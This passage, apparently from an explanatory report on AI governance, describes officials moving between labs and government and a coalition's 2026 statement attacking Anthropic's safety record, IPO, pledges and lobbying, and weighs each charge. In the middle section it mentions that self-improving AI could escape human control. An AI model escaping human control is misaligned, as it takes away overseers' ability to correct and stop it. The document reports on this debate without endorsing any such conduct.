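People also move between these organisations and government. In September 2026 Matt Clifford, who had helped organise Britain's 2023 summit, said he would step down as chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public research funder. Critics had objected to possible conflicts with his new full-time job at Anthropic, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The article also mentions a Financial Times report that the AI Security Institute had not received early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. Close ties evidently don't guarantee cooperation, but they give officials a reason to consider a future employer's interests, so disclosure and waiting periods are useful even where nobody has done anything wrong.

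### The November statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a short text declaring that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI that the company itself warns could escape human control. It also says Anthropic uses its reputation for safety to win over investors, staff and the public, while weakening its own pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation".

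The Center for AI Safety organised the statement. Its *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) states that the centre "joined" a coalition, but Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in the centre's newsletter, *AISN #86*, that it had led the statement. They counted more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November.

The signatories included Nate Soares of MIRI, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and the founders of ControlAI and PauseAI. Émile Torres, a prominent critic of effective altruism, also signed, as did Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. *'Not a safe AI company': MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Hendrycks as saying that members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything". That breadth makes the statement hard to dismiss as one faction's complaint, but it also limits what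 the coalition can ask for. The statement doesn't propose a bill, and people who want a pause could not agree on one with people who want acceleration.

Its three main charges are not equally strong. The first is well supported. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the company's filing for investors, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that recursive self-improvement is the core of its business plan. According to his summary, Anthropic told investors it would lose to its rivals without recursive self-improvement. Whether this is reckless depends on whether a careful company at the frontier makes the race safer or just faster, which has long been disputed.

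Anthropic did weaken its safety pledges, as the coalition says, but it did not do so "quietly", since it publicly announced and explained the February change.

Anthropic's lobbying record is mixed. Its requests weakened SB 1047 and its leaked draft included broad preemption, but it also endorsed SB 53 and the Illinois audit requirement. Mikhail Samin, a forum writer who signed the statement, alleges in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* that Anthropic's lobbyists sound much like OpenAI's when they discuss existential risk with officials in private. He invites readers to ask the officials. Without records of those meetings, this remains an allegation.

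Anthropic does not seem to have answered the November coalition's statement directly, though Amodei's December reply to Bullock addresses some of the same points. Sacks and the coalition both accuse Anthropic of using safety for its own benefit, but Sacks thinks it wants too much regulation, while many in the coalition think it wants too little. Amodei addressed the accusation that Anthropic wants too much regulation in an October 2025 statement, which The Decoder describes as a direct response to Sacks.

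Mowshowitz had taken a middle position in October, writing that a company can be the best available option and still be inadequate. He thinks Anthropic looks good to people who believe its methods can solve the problem, and that things look grim for everyone if they can't. Whether those methods can work is a technical question that can't be answered by knowing who funded an argument.

Some of the critics also have ties to AI laboratories. Igor Babuschkin, who signed the statement, co-founded Anthropic's competitor xAI, and xAI named Hendrycks as an adviser when it launched in 2023. These ties don't make the charges false. The offering went ahead the next day and raised more than $81 billion, though the statement may have discouraged some investors.
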